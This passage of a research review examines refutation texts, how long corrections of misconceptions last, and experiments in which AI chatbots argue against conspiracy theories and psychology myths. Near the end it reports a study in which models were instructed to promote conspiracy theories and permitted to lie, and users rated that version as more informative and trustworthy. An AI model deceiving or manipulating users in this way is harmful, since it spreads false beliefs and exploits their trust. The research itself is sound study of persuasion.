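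A later experiment on energy is harder to reconcile with the co-activation account. In *Comprehension processes and outcomes with refutation and expository texts* (2016), students also thought aloud, but the benefit of refutation had more to do with what they understood by the end than with how they processed the text while reading. If co-activation produces the benefit, it should leave some trace during reading, but people may not be able to report it if the first step is automatic, as the framework holds.

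The benefit of a refutation can also fade with time. In *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts*, people read a refutation and then a second text designed to bring the misconception back to mind. The refutation reduced interference from the misconception when the second text followed soon afterwards, but after a longer gap, readers could not carry over their revised knowledge.

### Whether the refutation or the explanation does the work

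In KReC, the explanation provides connections, and the refutation ensures that the old idea is active while the reader forms them. Experiments that track how smoothly people read suggest that the explanation has the larger effect. A refutation alone reduced the disruption that a commonsense belief caused during reading but did not eliminate it, while an explanation alone worked as well as the two combined.

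Refutation does seem to add something when the measure is what people believe after reading. Mason and Geller, in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, gave 95 undergraduates six common misconceptions about science to judge as true or false. Each student then read refutation texts about three of them and expository texts about the other three. The two versions of each text were nearly identical, but the expository one left out the refutation statement in the first paragraph. The students judged the misconceptions again straight after reading and two weeks later. The table shows how often they endorsed the misconceptions.

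| Text | Before reading | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Endorsement fell by 26 points after the expository texts and by 40 after the refutation texts, so the refutation statement added about 14 points to the fall. At two weeks the falls were 21 and 32 points, so the refutation statement still added about 11. On these figures, the shared explanation accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement. This may overstate the explanation's effect, because the experiment had no condition in which students read nothing about the misconception, and some may have changed their answers only because they had seen the question before.

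Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues (2020), in *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, found no benefit from adding a refutation to an explanation. They tested 161 first-year medical students in Leiden on blood flow. Blood speeds up where a vessel narrows, because the same volume has to pass through a smaller opening in the same time, but a common misconception is that it slows down, as cars do where a road narrows. Scores rose from 36.3 to 58.8 per cent among students who read refutation texts, and from 34.3 to 57.1 per cent among those who read the explanation without the refutation.

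The design may explain this result. The students had just answered multiple-choice questions in which the wrong options described likely misconceptions, and both kinds of text then gave the right answer to each question. A student who had chosen the option about blood slowing down could see the conflict even if the text didn't point it out. Mason and Geller also tested students beforehand, but they did not present their texts as answers to the test. A chatbot user who asks for a lesson plan hasn't taken a test, and has much less reason to compare the explanation with what they already believe.

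Versteeg and colleagues also asked the students how sure they were of each answer. Students who read refutations corrected 61.0 per cent of the wrong answers they had doubted, but only 35.8 per cent of those they had felt sure of. The gap was about as large with the ordinary texts. Van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues (2015) had reported the opposite in *Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions*, where refutations were especially good at correcting errors that people held with high confidence. So it is unclear whether a teacher who is certain of the distance theory would be harder or easier to correct than one who is guessing.

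If connections matter as much as KReC implies, a good analogy should strengthen a refutation. Skopeliti, Kyriakopoulou and Androutsopoulou (2025), in *Changing Pre-Service Teachers' Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning*, assigned 160 trainee teachers to read a refutational or an explanatory text, with or without analogies. The refutational text with analogies reduced conflicting beliefs the most. However, the topic was how far pupils should direct their own learning, which is more a matter of opinion than the Earth's orbit. The trainees also answered the final questionnaire straight after reading, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted. Still, the result gives some reason to add the analogy of the torch and the sheet of paper to a refutation of the distance theory.

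### The part that surprise plays

Mason and Geller asked students to rate, on a five-point scale, how surprising and confusing they found each text. Among students who had endorsed a misconception at the start, each extra point of surprise nearly tripled the odds that they would reject it immediately after reading, and nearly doubled the odds two weeks later. Confusion made no significant difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that people need to feel confused before they change their minds, although confusion ratings may not capture cognitive conflict very well.

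Students found the refutation texts more surprising, and surprise partly mediated the texts' advantage, meaning that it statistically accounted for a small part of it. Multiplying the coefficients along the path through surprise gives about 0.04 of a total effect of 0.23 immediately after reading, or roughly a fifth, and about an eighth at two weeks.

The analysis also does not establish that surprise causes people to revise their beliefs. Mason and Geller did not vary surprise experimentally, and they describe this part of the work as exploratory. They suggest that surprise may make people pay more attention to the correct information, but it may also be a sign that a reader has already understood that the text contradicts them. In that case, an assistant would gain nothing by telling users that a correction will surprise them.

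### How large the advantage is

Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies from 71 articles, with 10,265 participants in total, that compared refutation texts with other texts on the same scientific content. The studies used many different tests, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale by dividing the difference between the groups' average scores by the spread of scores:

g = (average with refutation text − average with comparison text) / standard deviation

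They also applied a small correction for studies with few participants. With this correction, people who read refutation texts scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on accurate beliefs (67 studies) and 0.38 lower on inaccurate ones (only 10 studies). In the studies that measured prior beliefs, adjusting for them changed the figures only slightly, to 0.36 and 0.31.

To see what 0.37 means, suppose people who read an ordinary explanation of the seasons average 60 out of 100 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15. People who read the refutation would then average between 65 and 66. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the refutation would do better than about 64 per cent of those who read the explanation. A randomly chosen reader of the refutation would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the explanation about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the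 texts worked equally well.

This effect is modest, but it measures only what refutation adds to a text that already explains the correct idea. People likely learn more than this from a refutation text as a whole.

Danielson and colleagues found no significant effect on attitudes or emotions, but the estimates are imprecise because only seven studies measured each. For positive emotions, the average effect was 0.24, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.82, so refutation texts could make reading noticeably more or less pleasant. The evidence doesn't show that people resent refutations, but it is too limited for a developer to rule out that users will.

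### Where the advantage holds

The researchers then tested 26 possible moderators, which are features of a study that could make the effect larger or smaller. These included the subject, the length and style of the texts, the readers' education and the type of test, and none made a significant difference. Refutation texts had an advantage even on controversial topics such as vaccines and climate change, where it was 0.46, compared with 0.39 on uncontroversial ones.

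The effect of refutation texts seems to vary more than Danielson and colleagues conclude. They report that refutation texts do better than other texts with little variation between circumstances. But they also estimate that the effect on accurate beliefs in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26, so some refutation texts could do worse than an ordinary explanation. The 26 moderators they tested did not explain why the results differ, and the researchers acknowledge that some comparisons included very few studies.

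In one of those small groups, made up of four studies, people read the texts outside any course and with no teacher or other authority present, which is the closest match to someone alone with a chatbot. The advantage was 0.24 and not significant when the researchers compared final scores, but 0.58 and significant when they compared changes in belief. With so few studies, the true figure could be either of these or quite different.

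The delay between reading and testing made no significant difference either. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) reports an earlier meta-analysis's results for different delays.

| Time of test | Comparisons | Advantage of refutation text |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 17 | 0.39 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 11 | 0.38 |
| 8 days to 1 month | 13 | 0.43 |
| More than 1 month | 2 | 0.56 |

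These numbers compare people who read a refutation with people who read something else and waited just as long. The advantage can hold steady while both groups slip back, as happened to some extent in Mason and Geller's experiment, so the numbers don't prove that corrections last. The figures for different delays also come from different studies, and the figure for the longest delay is based on two comparisons.

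Danielson and colleagues left out studies in which people took turns discussing the material with a teacher, another student or an intelligent tutor. Their results therefore apply to a passage an assistant writes, but not necessarily to the conversation around it, where the user can interrupt, object or ask for an example.

### How far to trust the averages

Schroeder and Kucera's overall result was close to that of the later meta-analysis. They found an advantage of 0.41 for refutation texts across 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants, and only five comparisons favoured the other text. The two meta-analyses drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

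Studies with disappointing results may be missing from the literature. In Schroeder and Kucera's sample, the average advantage of refutation texts was 0.45 in journal articles but only 0.11 in dissertations, which people can usually finish whatever the results. A statistical adjustment for missing studies lowered the overall average from 0.41 to 0.28. Schroeder and Kucera considered this a modest change, and their other checks found no significant bias. Danielson and colleagues included 18 unpublished articles and found a smaller gap, 0.39 in published work and 0.31 in unpublished work. An advantage of about 0.3 seems a safer working figure than 0.4.

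Zengilowski and others published a more sceptical review in 2021. They objected that most experiments used one topic and one set of texts, so a good result might reflect one well-written passage. Nearly half of the articles they reviewed covered six subjects, including the seasons. They also found mixed evidence on whether the benefits last.

Schroeder and Kucera concede that combining many experiments only partly answers the objection about topics. Mason and Geller responded to it more directly by using six topics with the same students. The advantage of refutation did not differ significantly between topics, though 95 students may be too few to reveal a difference. Results can vary even within one topic. A 2017 study by Lucia Mason and others, which Danielson and colleagues list among those on the seasons, contributed four comparisons to Schroeder and Kucera's analysis. Three strongly favoured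 refutation, with effects from 0.67 to 0.92, and the fourth favoured the other text by 0.24.

Another concern is that only 14 per cent of the articles in the sceptical review had no pretest. A pretest may bring the misconception to mind, which is part of what a refutation does. Danielson and colleagues mention an experiment by Jin and others in which only some participants took a pretest. Those who took it did better, but refutation texts still outperformed expository texts. This matters for assistants because they normally encounter a user's misconception without having tested the user first.

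### Whether repeating a myth strengthens it

Because a refutation has to repeat the false belief, some researchers have feared that it could strengthen the belief, which they call a backfire effect. Danielson and colleagues describe three suggested causes. Repetition might make the myth more familiar, so that people later remember the claim but forget that it is false. Too many counterarguments might make a refutation so complicated that it puts people off. People might also argue back when a correction threatens values central to their identity.

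According to Danielson and colleagues, cases where repeating a misconception strengthens it have turned out to be rare and small, and their own meta-analysis found no sign of widespread backfire. On average, people who read refutation texts ended up with fewer false beliefs than people who read texts that never mentioned the misconception, which is the opposite of what we would expect if repeating misconceptions usually strengthened them. The result for controversial topics also doesn't support the idea that refutations generally fail when values are at stake.

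Averages can still hide a minority whose beliefs grew stronger, like the reader in Chinn and Brewer's study who took evidence against the meteor theory as further proof of it. Versteeg and colleagues provide a partial check because they counted how many answers changed from right to wrong. The figure was 9.4 per cent with refutation texts and 9.0 per cent with ordinary ones. Some students did get worse, but stating the misconception seems to have contributed little to this.

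Making a misconception more familiar is least worrying when the person already believes it. The teacher's request contains the distance theory, so an assistant that repeats the theory to reject it isn't introducing it to the teacher. But some of the pupils may never have wondered why summer is hot, and a lesson that opens with the distance theory would introduce them to it. Asking the class for their own explanations first would show the teacher whether there is a misconception to refute.

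## How long corrections last

If the teacher correctly says that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons right after reading the assistant's refutation, with the explanation still on the screen, that doesn't show the correction will last. A test of lasting correction has to come later and without help, and it should preferably include a question the teacher has never seen.

### Three tests of the same teacher

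An immediate test shows whether the teacher followed the explanation and was willing to repeat it. Asking "What causes the seasons?" again a month later shows whether the answer has stayed in memory, but the teacher could pass by remembering the word "tilt" without understanding why it matters. A new problem is harder to answer from memory, such as why snow in London melts sooner on the south-facing side of a roof than on the north-facing side. Both sides are practically the same distance from the Sun, so the teacher has to use the angle of the light. A teacher might pass the first two tests and fail this one, while another might forget the phrase "axial tilt" and still explain why the snow melts unevenly.

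The teacher can get help from the chat history, from a question that hints at its answer ("Is it the tilt?") or from the assistant itself. If the teacher asks again in spring, the assistant will give the right answer whether or not the teacher has learned anything.

Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, tested beliefs both directly and indirectly. Participants rated myths as true or false and also answered questions such as what percentage of lies FBI detectives can catch just by looking at physical tells. Someone who no longer believes that liars give themselves away physically should name a low figure. The two measures followed the same pattern in this study, according to Poynter (2017), but they don't always agree.

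### Using a claim one remembers is false

Psychologists call it the continued influence effect when people keep using a claim in their reasoning after someone has corrected it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read a fictitious report that a waterworks has shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals in the water. Later in the report, they read that no evidence incriminates the company, but they still tend to agree that it should take responsibility.

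Some people remember a correction and still rely on the misinformation. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, between 23 and 28 per cent of participants recalled the correction but referred to the misinformation in at least one answer. Another 13 to 20 per cent did not recall the correction, and 36 to 44 per cent recalled it and never used the misinformation. A single reference was enough to put someone in the first group, which is a strict standard. This reliance does not appear in every experiment. In one with 166 people in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, those who read a false claim and its correction relied on the claim no more than those who read only the correction.

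A corrected claim can continue to influence people for several reasons, and one is that they sometimes remember the correction but don't believe it. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky in which people were told that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly, and later that they were not. More than 40 per cent of the people who remembered this correction did not accept it, and those people used the original claim about as often as people who had never received a correction.

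These stories are invented, and participants have known the false claim for only a few minutes. Someone who has held a misconception for twenty years has used it far more often. The teacher might answer "tilt" when asked what causes the seasons and still plan an activity in which pupils walk closer to a lamp to show summer.

### Forgetting the correction or rejecting it

Belief regression is the drift back towards a false belief in the weeks after a correction. It could happen because people forget the correction or come to doubt it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues designed their study to distinguish these explanations. They asked 612 American adults to rate 16 false and 16 true statements from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Two thirds of the participants then read a short refutation of each false statement, which cited a reputable source. They rated the statements again straight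 away and a month later. Both times, they also said whether the researchers had told them each statement was true or false.

The researchers measured regression with an index:

b = (rating after a month − rating straight after) / (rating before − rating straight after)

If the teacher rated the distance theory 8 before the correction, 1 straight after it and 4 a month later, *b* would be 3/7, or about 0.43, meaning the teacher had lost 43 per cent of the improvement. A value of 0 means no regression, and 1 means a return to the starting point. About 78 per cent of participants fell between 0 and 1. Another 12 per cent fell below 0, meaning their beliefs kept improving after the correction. The remaining 10 per cent ended up believing the false statements more than they had at the start, though some of that may be ordinary fluctuation in ratings.

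The table breaks down the cases where people believed a false statement after it was corrected, as a share of all ratings of the corrected statements.

| The person believes the statement and … | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| remembers that the researchers called it false | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| thinks that the researchers called it true | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| is unsure what the researchers said | 0.6% | 5.6% |
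| All cases | 11.7% | 27.4% |

Rejection of the correction explains most of the failures straight afterwards, but none of the increase in failures over the month. After adjustment for unreliable measurement, how well people remembered the correction accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in how far they returned to their earlier belief.

Some of the false memories in the table could, however, be a result of renewed belief. People who have returned to a belief and can't remember the correction may guess that the researchers said the statement was true. The order of the memory and belief questions made no difference to the ratings, but this does not rule out such guesses. The statements were also fairly unemotional, and people with more at stake might reject more corrections. For something like the seasons, forgetting the correction seems a bigger danger than rejecting it, and a more forceful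 argument at the time would do little to prevent forgetting.

The effects of fact-checking political claims also fade quickly. Eight experiments during the 2020 US election, with 17,629 participants, tested people immediately and again after a week. Coppock's *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports that 48.9 per cent of the initial effect remained after a week, correcting the original article's figure of 66 per cent. Coppock also withdraws the claim that the effect was detectable after more than two weeks. The corrected estimate for that later test is 34.3 per cent, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and only one of the six corrections tested at that point still had a clear effect.

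Corrections in science lessons may last longer than fact-checks. In Mason and Geller's refutation experiment, most of the benefit remained after two weeks. People can reuse an explanation of Earth's tilt, whereas a fact-check of a politician's statement is usually just one more thing to remember.

### Trainee teachers a month later

Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020), in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, measured what future teachers believed and what they planned to do in class. First, 64 students at two colleges in the Basque Country rated statements about education on a five-point scale from definitely false to definitely true. They also rated, on a six-point scale, how likely they were to use or recommend various teaching methods. Nine of the statements were misconceptions that the researchers planned to refute, and nine of the methods relied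 on those misconceptions.

Six to seven weeks later, each student read refutation texts about six of the nine misconceptions and nothing about the other three. Three of the six texts also discredited the source of the misconception. The students repeated the questionnaire immediately after reading and again 30 days later.

Immediately after reading, the students believed the refuted misconceptions significantly less than the three they had read nothing about. Discrediting the source did not strengthen the effect. After 30 days, belief in the refuted misconceptions had returned to about its starting level, though it was still slightly lower than belief in the other three, and the difference was statistically significant. Ferrero and colleagues reasonably call the effect short-lived.

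The results for the students' plans were even less encouraging. Their intention to use the doubtful methods dipped after the reading session and then rose again, whether or not they had read a refutation of the idea behind the method. There was therefore no evidence that the refutations changed what the students meant to do. A trainee can apparently agree that an idea about teaching is false and still intend to teach by it. Nobody watched the students teach, so their practice may have differed from their intentions.

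Information that students came across during the month may also have mattered. Those who had received further information consistent with the refutations rated the misconceptions 2.64 on average, compared with 3.22 for those who had received none. The researchers did not assign anyone to receive this information, so the students who got it may have differed in other ways.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, with working teachers, the effects had disappeared within a month. But Ferrero and colleagues also cite a study by Hynd and others, which taught trainee teachers about projectile motion using refutation texts and demonstrations. The effect there was still significant after two months. Ferrero and colleagues suggest that people trust experts more about physics than about education, where beliefs depend more on the surrounding culture. If so, the teacher's new explanation of the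 seasons is more likely to last than a new view of how children learn. This is only a plausible guess, because one study had 64 students and the other used different materials.

### What an average correction achieves

Researchers also disagree about how well corrections of science misinformation work in the first place. A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk it did not succeed on average. After they corrected some coding errors, the analysis covered 75 studies and 245 effects, with an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues object that this near-zero result comes from pooling two different kinds of effect.

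Suppose people rate their belief in a claim at 30 out of 100. A false article raises the rating to 70, and a correction brings it down to 50. The correction effect is the 20-point drop, and the persistence effect is the 20 points that remain above the starting rating. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence effects a minus sign and averaged them with correction effects, so this example would average to zero even though the correction halved the article's effect.

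A little algebra shows what their average measures. If misinformation raises belief by *M* and the correction lowers it by *C*, then *M* − *C* remains. With equal weights, the average is

[C − (M − C)] / 2 = C − M/2

This value is zero when the correction removes exactly half of the misinformation's effect, so zero does not mean that corrections do nothing.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the two kinds of effect in the corrected data. The average correction effect was 0.48 and the average persistence effect was −0.39, both statistically significant. Taken at face value, these figures would mean corrections undo a little over half of the damage. Simmons advises against citing even the separate averages, because the studies behind them differ so much.

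Chan and Albarracín (2025) respond in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that they never claimed corrections had no effect. Using a different statistical model from Simmons's, they estimate the correction effect at 0.39. They defend the pooled figure by arguing that debunking means getting rid of a false belief, not just weakening it. They add that only 28 per cent of the experiments measured both effects, so pooling let them use more of the data.

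Studies with weak correction effects seem to be missing from the literature, and so do studies with weak persistence effects. Pooling the two kinds of effect produces a more symmetrical set of results, which Chan and Albarracín take as a sign that the combined measure is sound. But two publication biases that skew results in opposite directions can also make a plot symmetrical without making the average more meaningful.

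The two sides also disagree about how other researchers have read the meta-analysis. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers that used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracín counted six. *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (Hu, Lu and Yang, 2025) reran the original analysis and reproduced its main results, with some discrepancies, but the dispute is mainly about how to interpret the average. Despite the dispute, Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, both helped write *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement that appeared two weeks after the exchange.

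Butler and colleagues make the stronger case about the word "unsuccessful", and Chan and Albarracín are right that a reduced belief can still do harm. For an assistant's user, the correction effect is easier to measure than persistence. Persistence has no natural baseline, because nobody knows what the teacher would think about the seasons without twenty years of the distance theory. These averages also don't measure how long a correction lasts.

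### What makes corrections last longer

How long a correction lasts depends partly on how much it explains. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky gave 93 undergraduates corrections that either just called a claim a myth or added three or four sentences explaining why. They tested separate groups immediately, after half an hour and after a week. The more detailed corrections produced more lasting changes in belief. In a second experiment, people over 65 were worse at retaining corrections.

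Offering a causal alternative (another explanation for whatever the false claim explained) also helps. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* compared corrections that addressed the false claim directly with ones that referred to it only vaguely, each with and without an alternative. The figures for each kind of correction are reductions in people's references to the misinformation, compared with no correction.

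| Correction | Reduction in score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with an alternative | 2.53 | 24% |
| Direct, no alternative | 1.92 | 15% |
| Vague, with an alternative | 2.51 | 23% |
| Vague, no alternative | −0.04 | 0% |

A vague correction with no alternative explanation had no effect, so an assistant that only calls the distance account "a bit of a simplification" may do no more good than one that says nothing. These results concern reliance on misinformation and do not by themselves show that offering an alternative slows forgetting.

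Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, provide better evidence on that point. Their corrections of false headlines showed the false detail labelled as false, the true detail labelled as true, or one after the other. They retested 351 people after a week and another 369 after a month. Straight after the corrections, labelling the false detail worked as well as showing both. After a month, it worked no better than showing only the true detail, and showing both worked best. People also recognised these fuller corrections more often. However, participants saw them for 16 seconds and the others for 8, so the extra time may explain some of the advantage. On this evidence, the correction "it isn't distance" would fade faster than "it isn't distance, it's the tilt".

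Reminders after a conversation can make a correction last longer. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks. In the second experiment, some participants received reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* reports that the effects normally weakened after five to seven days but lasted up to two weeks with reminders. Repeating the facts may also help. In *Do Corrective Effects Last?*, the effects of corrections about immigration were still detectable after four weeks, and repeated exposure made them last longer.

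Surprisingly, a reminder works without restating the fact-check. Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) explains that people may still know the correction but no longer readily think of it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants often misremembered what they had read. Both may be right, since the second study waited a month, and a prompt to think can only bring back a correction that is still in memory. Because reminders also help, a fair test of whether a correction lasts should come well after the last reminder.

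The teacher could instead try to recall the explanation, which psychologists call retrieval practice. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* describes an experiment by Wheeler and others in which people either studied a list of 40 words five times or studied it once and then tried to recall it four times. Those who only studied remembered more after five minutes, but those who practised recall remembered more after a week. Across many studies, the advantage of retrieval practice is about 0.50 to 0.63 standard deviations. The size of the advantage depends on what retrieval practice is compared with, and *Re-examining the testing effect as a learning strategy* argues that its well-known advantage over drawing concept maps came from the way researchers had run the comparison.

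This evidence comes from ordinary learning, in which people have no competing idea to recall. *The Testing Effect for Visual Materials Depends on Preexisting Knowledge* describes an account in which practice strengthens only the items that people recall. A teacher who tries to recall why summer is hot and comes up with the distance theory might therefore rehearse the mistake. An assistant that asks the question again a week later should follow the teacher's attempt with the right answer.

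Asking learners to produce their own explanations has similar support. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) notes that people who pause while reading a textbook chapter to ask themselves "Why might that be?" can understand it better than people who read it twice. This result is also about ordinary study, and it doesn't show that self-explanation keeps a misconception from returning. But if the teacher's explanation is that the tilt brings London closer to the Sun, the assistant can at least correct the mistake immediately.

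## What conversations with AI do to people's misconceptions

Unlike a refutation text, which gives every reader the same argument, an assistant can ask the teacher why they think distance causes the seasons, then respond to that reason and to the teacher's objections. Since 2024, several experiments have tested whether such conversations change beliefs. In most of them, the researchers instructed the model to argue against the belief. Everyday assistants usually have no such instruction, and some of the experiments without one had much worse results.

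### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

Most of this research follows the design of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to that evidence, while a control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Participants' belief in conspiracy theories they had not discussed also fell.

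A 20 per cent fall leaves most of the belief in place, since someone who rated a theory 80 out of 100 would end up at about 64. But many psychologists had thought that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs. These results suggest that earlier corrections often failed because they were too general. The model also seems to have persuaded people without making things up. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of its claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false.

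*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The fall of about 20 per cent and its persistence did not change. The two-month follow-up comes from the first of their two experiments, which had 748 people before dropouts.

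The best reason to trust the result is that others have replicated it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Members of the original team have also extended the method. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that it works on some very old prejudices. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. The dialogues reduced confidence in these claims more than simply saying the claim was incorrect did.

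Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that the method also works on theories that are still emerging. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test after the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump, which some Democrats thought was faked and some Republicans thought was an inside job. Five-turn dialogues reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with an unrelated chat or a fact sheet. After a second attempt two months later, people in the dialogue group were half as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about the new event.

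### Why the dialogues work

Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to isolate the cause in *Just the facts* (2025), an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the dialogue. Corbett and Tangen (2025) report in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* that the effect disappeared when the model tried to persuade people without using arguments or evidence, but remained when it presented the facts without trying to persuade anyone.

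Other findings suggest that specific facts matter most. Hopkins and colleagues found that tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information alone. People respond about as well when they think the facts come from a person, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis by Stasielowicz in which checking a theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. Offering another explanation of the events also helped, as research on conceptual change would predict. The study of the assassination attempt is a partial exception because, according to its analysis of the conversations, the model encouraged caution and critical thinking as well as supplying facts.

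A model can also use its persuasive ability to spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, and the debunking version was not consistently more persuasive. People who had talked to the version that promoted the theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and afterwards trusted AI more, than those who had talked to the debunking version, so choosing between the two by user ratings would have favored the one that promoted the theory.

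Some of the results were more encouraging. Debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

### A dialogue compared with a textbook passage

Unlike many conspiracy theories, a misconception about the seasons usually isn't part of a wider outlook. Corbett and Tangen tested the method on ordinary myths about psychology, such as the ideas that people learn best in their preferred "learning style" or use only 10 per cent of their brains. They asked 375 adults to rate 16 myths from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), then explain why they believed the one they rated highest.

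One group discussed that myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds. Another read a textbook-style passage about it, and a third chatted with the model about healthcare, firefighters, or cats and dogs. The table shows the average rating of the chosen myth among people who answered every survey.

| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue about the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
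| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

After adjustment for starting beliefs, the dialogue group's belief in their myth was 9.8 points lower than the passage group's immediately afterwards and 12.2 points lower at 10 days. At two months the difference was 8.1 points and no longer statistically significant, though both groups still believed their myth significantly less than the group that had the unrelated chat.

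Corbett and Tangen describe the dialogue and the passage as converging, but the dialogue's lead shrank by less than 2 points between the first day and the two-month follow-up. The confidence interval for the two-month lead runs from 1 point in favor of the passage to 17 points in favor of the dialogue. The study was too small to show whether the dialogue kept or lost its advantage.

How well the corrections lasted depends on the comparison. Between the first day and two months, average belief rose by only 4 or 5 points in the two groups that received a correction, but fell by 10 points in the group that had the unrelated chat. The researchers had picked each person's highest rating, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people answer again. If that would have happened in every group, the fairest test is the gap between each correction and the unrelated chat. This gap shrank from 37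 points to 20 for the dialogue and from 27 to 12 for the passage.

Dropout rates differed between the groups, which makes these comparisons less certain. By two months, 11.2 per cent of the dialogue group, 8.0 per cent of the passage group and 20.0 per cent of the unrelated-chat group had dropped out. Those who left had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed, but their beliefs may have changed differently afterwards.

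It is also unclear whether the passage was a refutation text. Corbett and Tangen call it a "textbook-style refutation", but they instructed the language model that wrote the passages to address each myth indirectly, "without explicitly mentioning or refuting it". The model did not fully follow this instruction. Its sample passage about the brain explains neurons and brain imaging for several hundred words and ends by calling the 10 per cent claim a myth. The passages therefore fall somewhere between expository and refutation texts.

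A proper refutation text might have done as well as the dialogue. In the meta-analyses, refutation texts beat other texts by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the passage group's ratings was about 33 points, so the lower figure would equal about 10 points here, the same as the dialogue's initial lead. This experiment doesn't show how much of that lead came from the conversation, the tailoring or the more direct contradiction. Corbett and Tangen cite a study by Dersch and others in which refutation texts tailored to teachers' earlier answers worked better than generic ones, so tailoring may provide some of its benefit without a conversation.

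Average ratings of the other 15 myths fell by about 2 points in all three groups immediately afterwards, so the dialogue had no effect on them. Corbett and Tangen think psychology myths are isolated errors, so giving up one does not weaken the others. Participants rated the dialogue more engaging than the passage (85 out of 100 against 75), but the chat about pets, healthcare or firefighters scored 82 without correcting anything, so engagement is a poor guide to learning.

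### A chatbot that discusses without correcting

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) compared a chatbot that tried to correct people with one that only discussed their beliefs. Participants rated ten common investing misconceptions from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). One was that trading costs nothing if the broker charges no commission. Participants explained why they held their strongest misconception, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of four activities.

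The table shows how average belief changed compared with the group that did an unrelated task. It also shows how many people in each group became entrenched, which Ross and colleagues define as moving at least 5 points further towards the misconception.

| Activity | Change in belief | Entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o argues against the belief | −49.1 | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o discusses the belief neutrally | +2.4 (not significant) | 27.6% |
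| Participant writes out their reasons | +0.8 (not significant) | 19.6% |
| Unrelated task (defining financial terms) | – | 10.8% |

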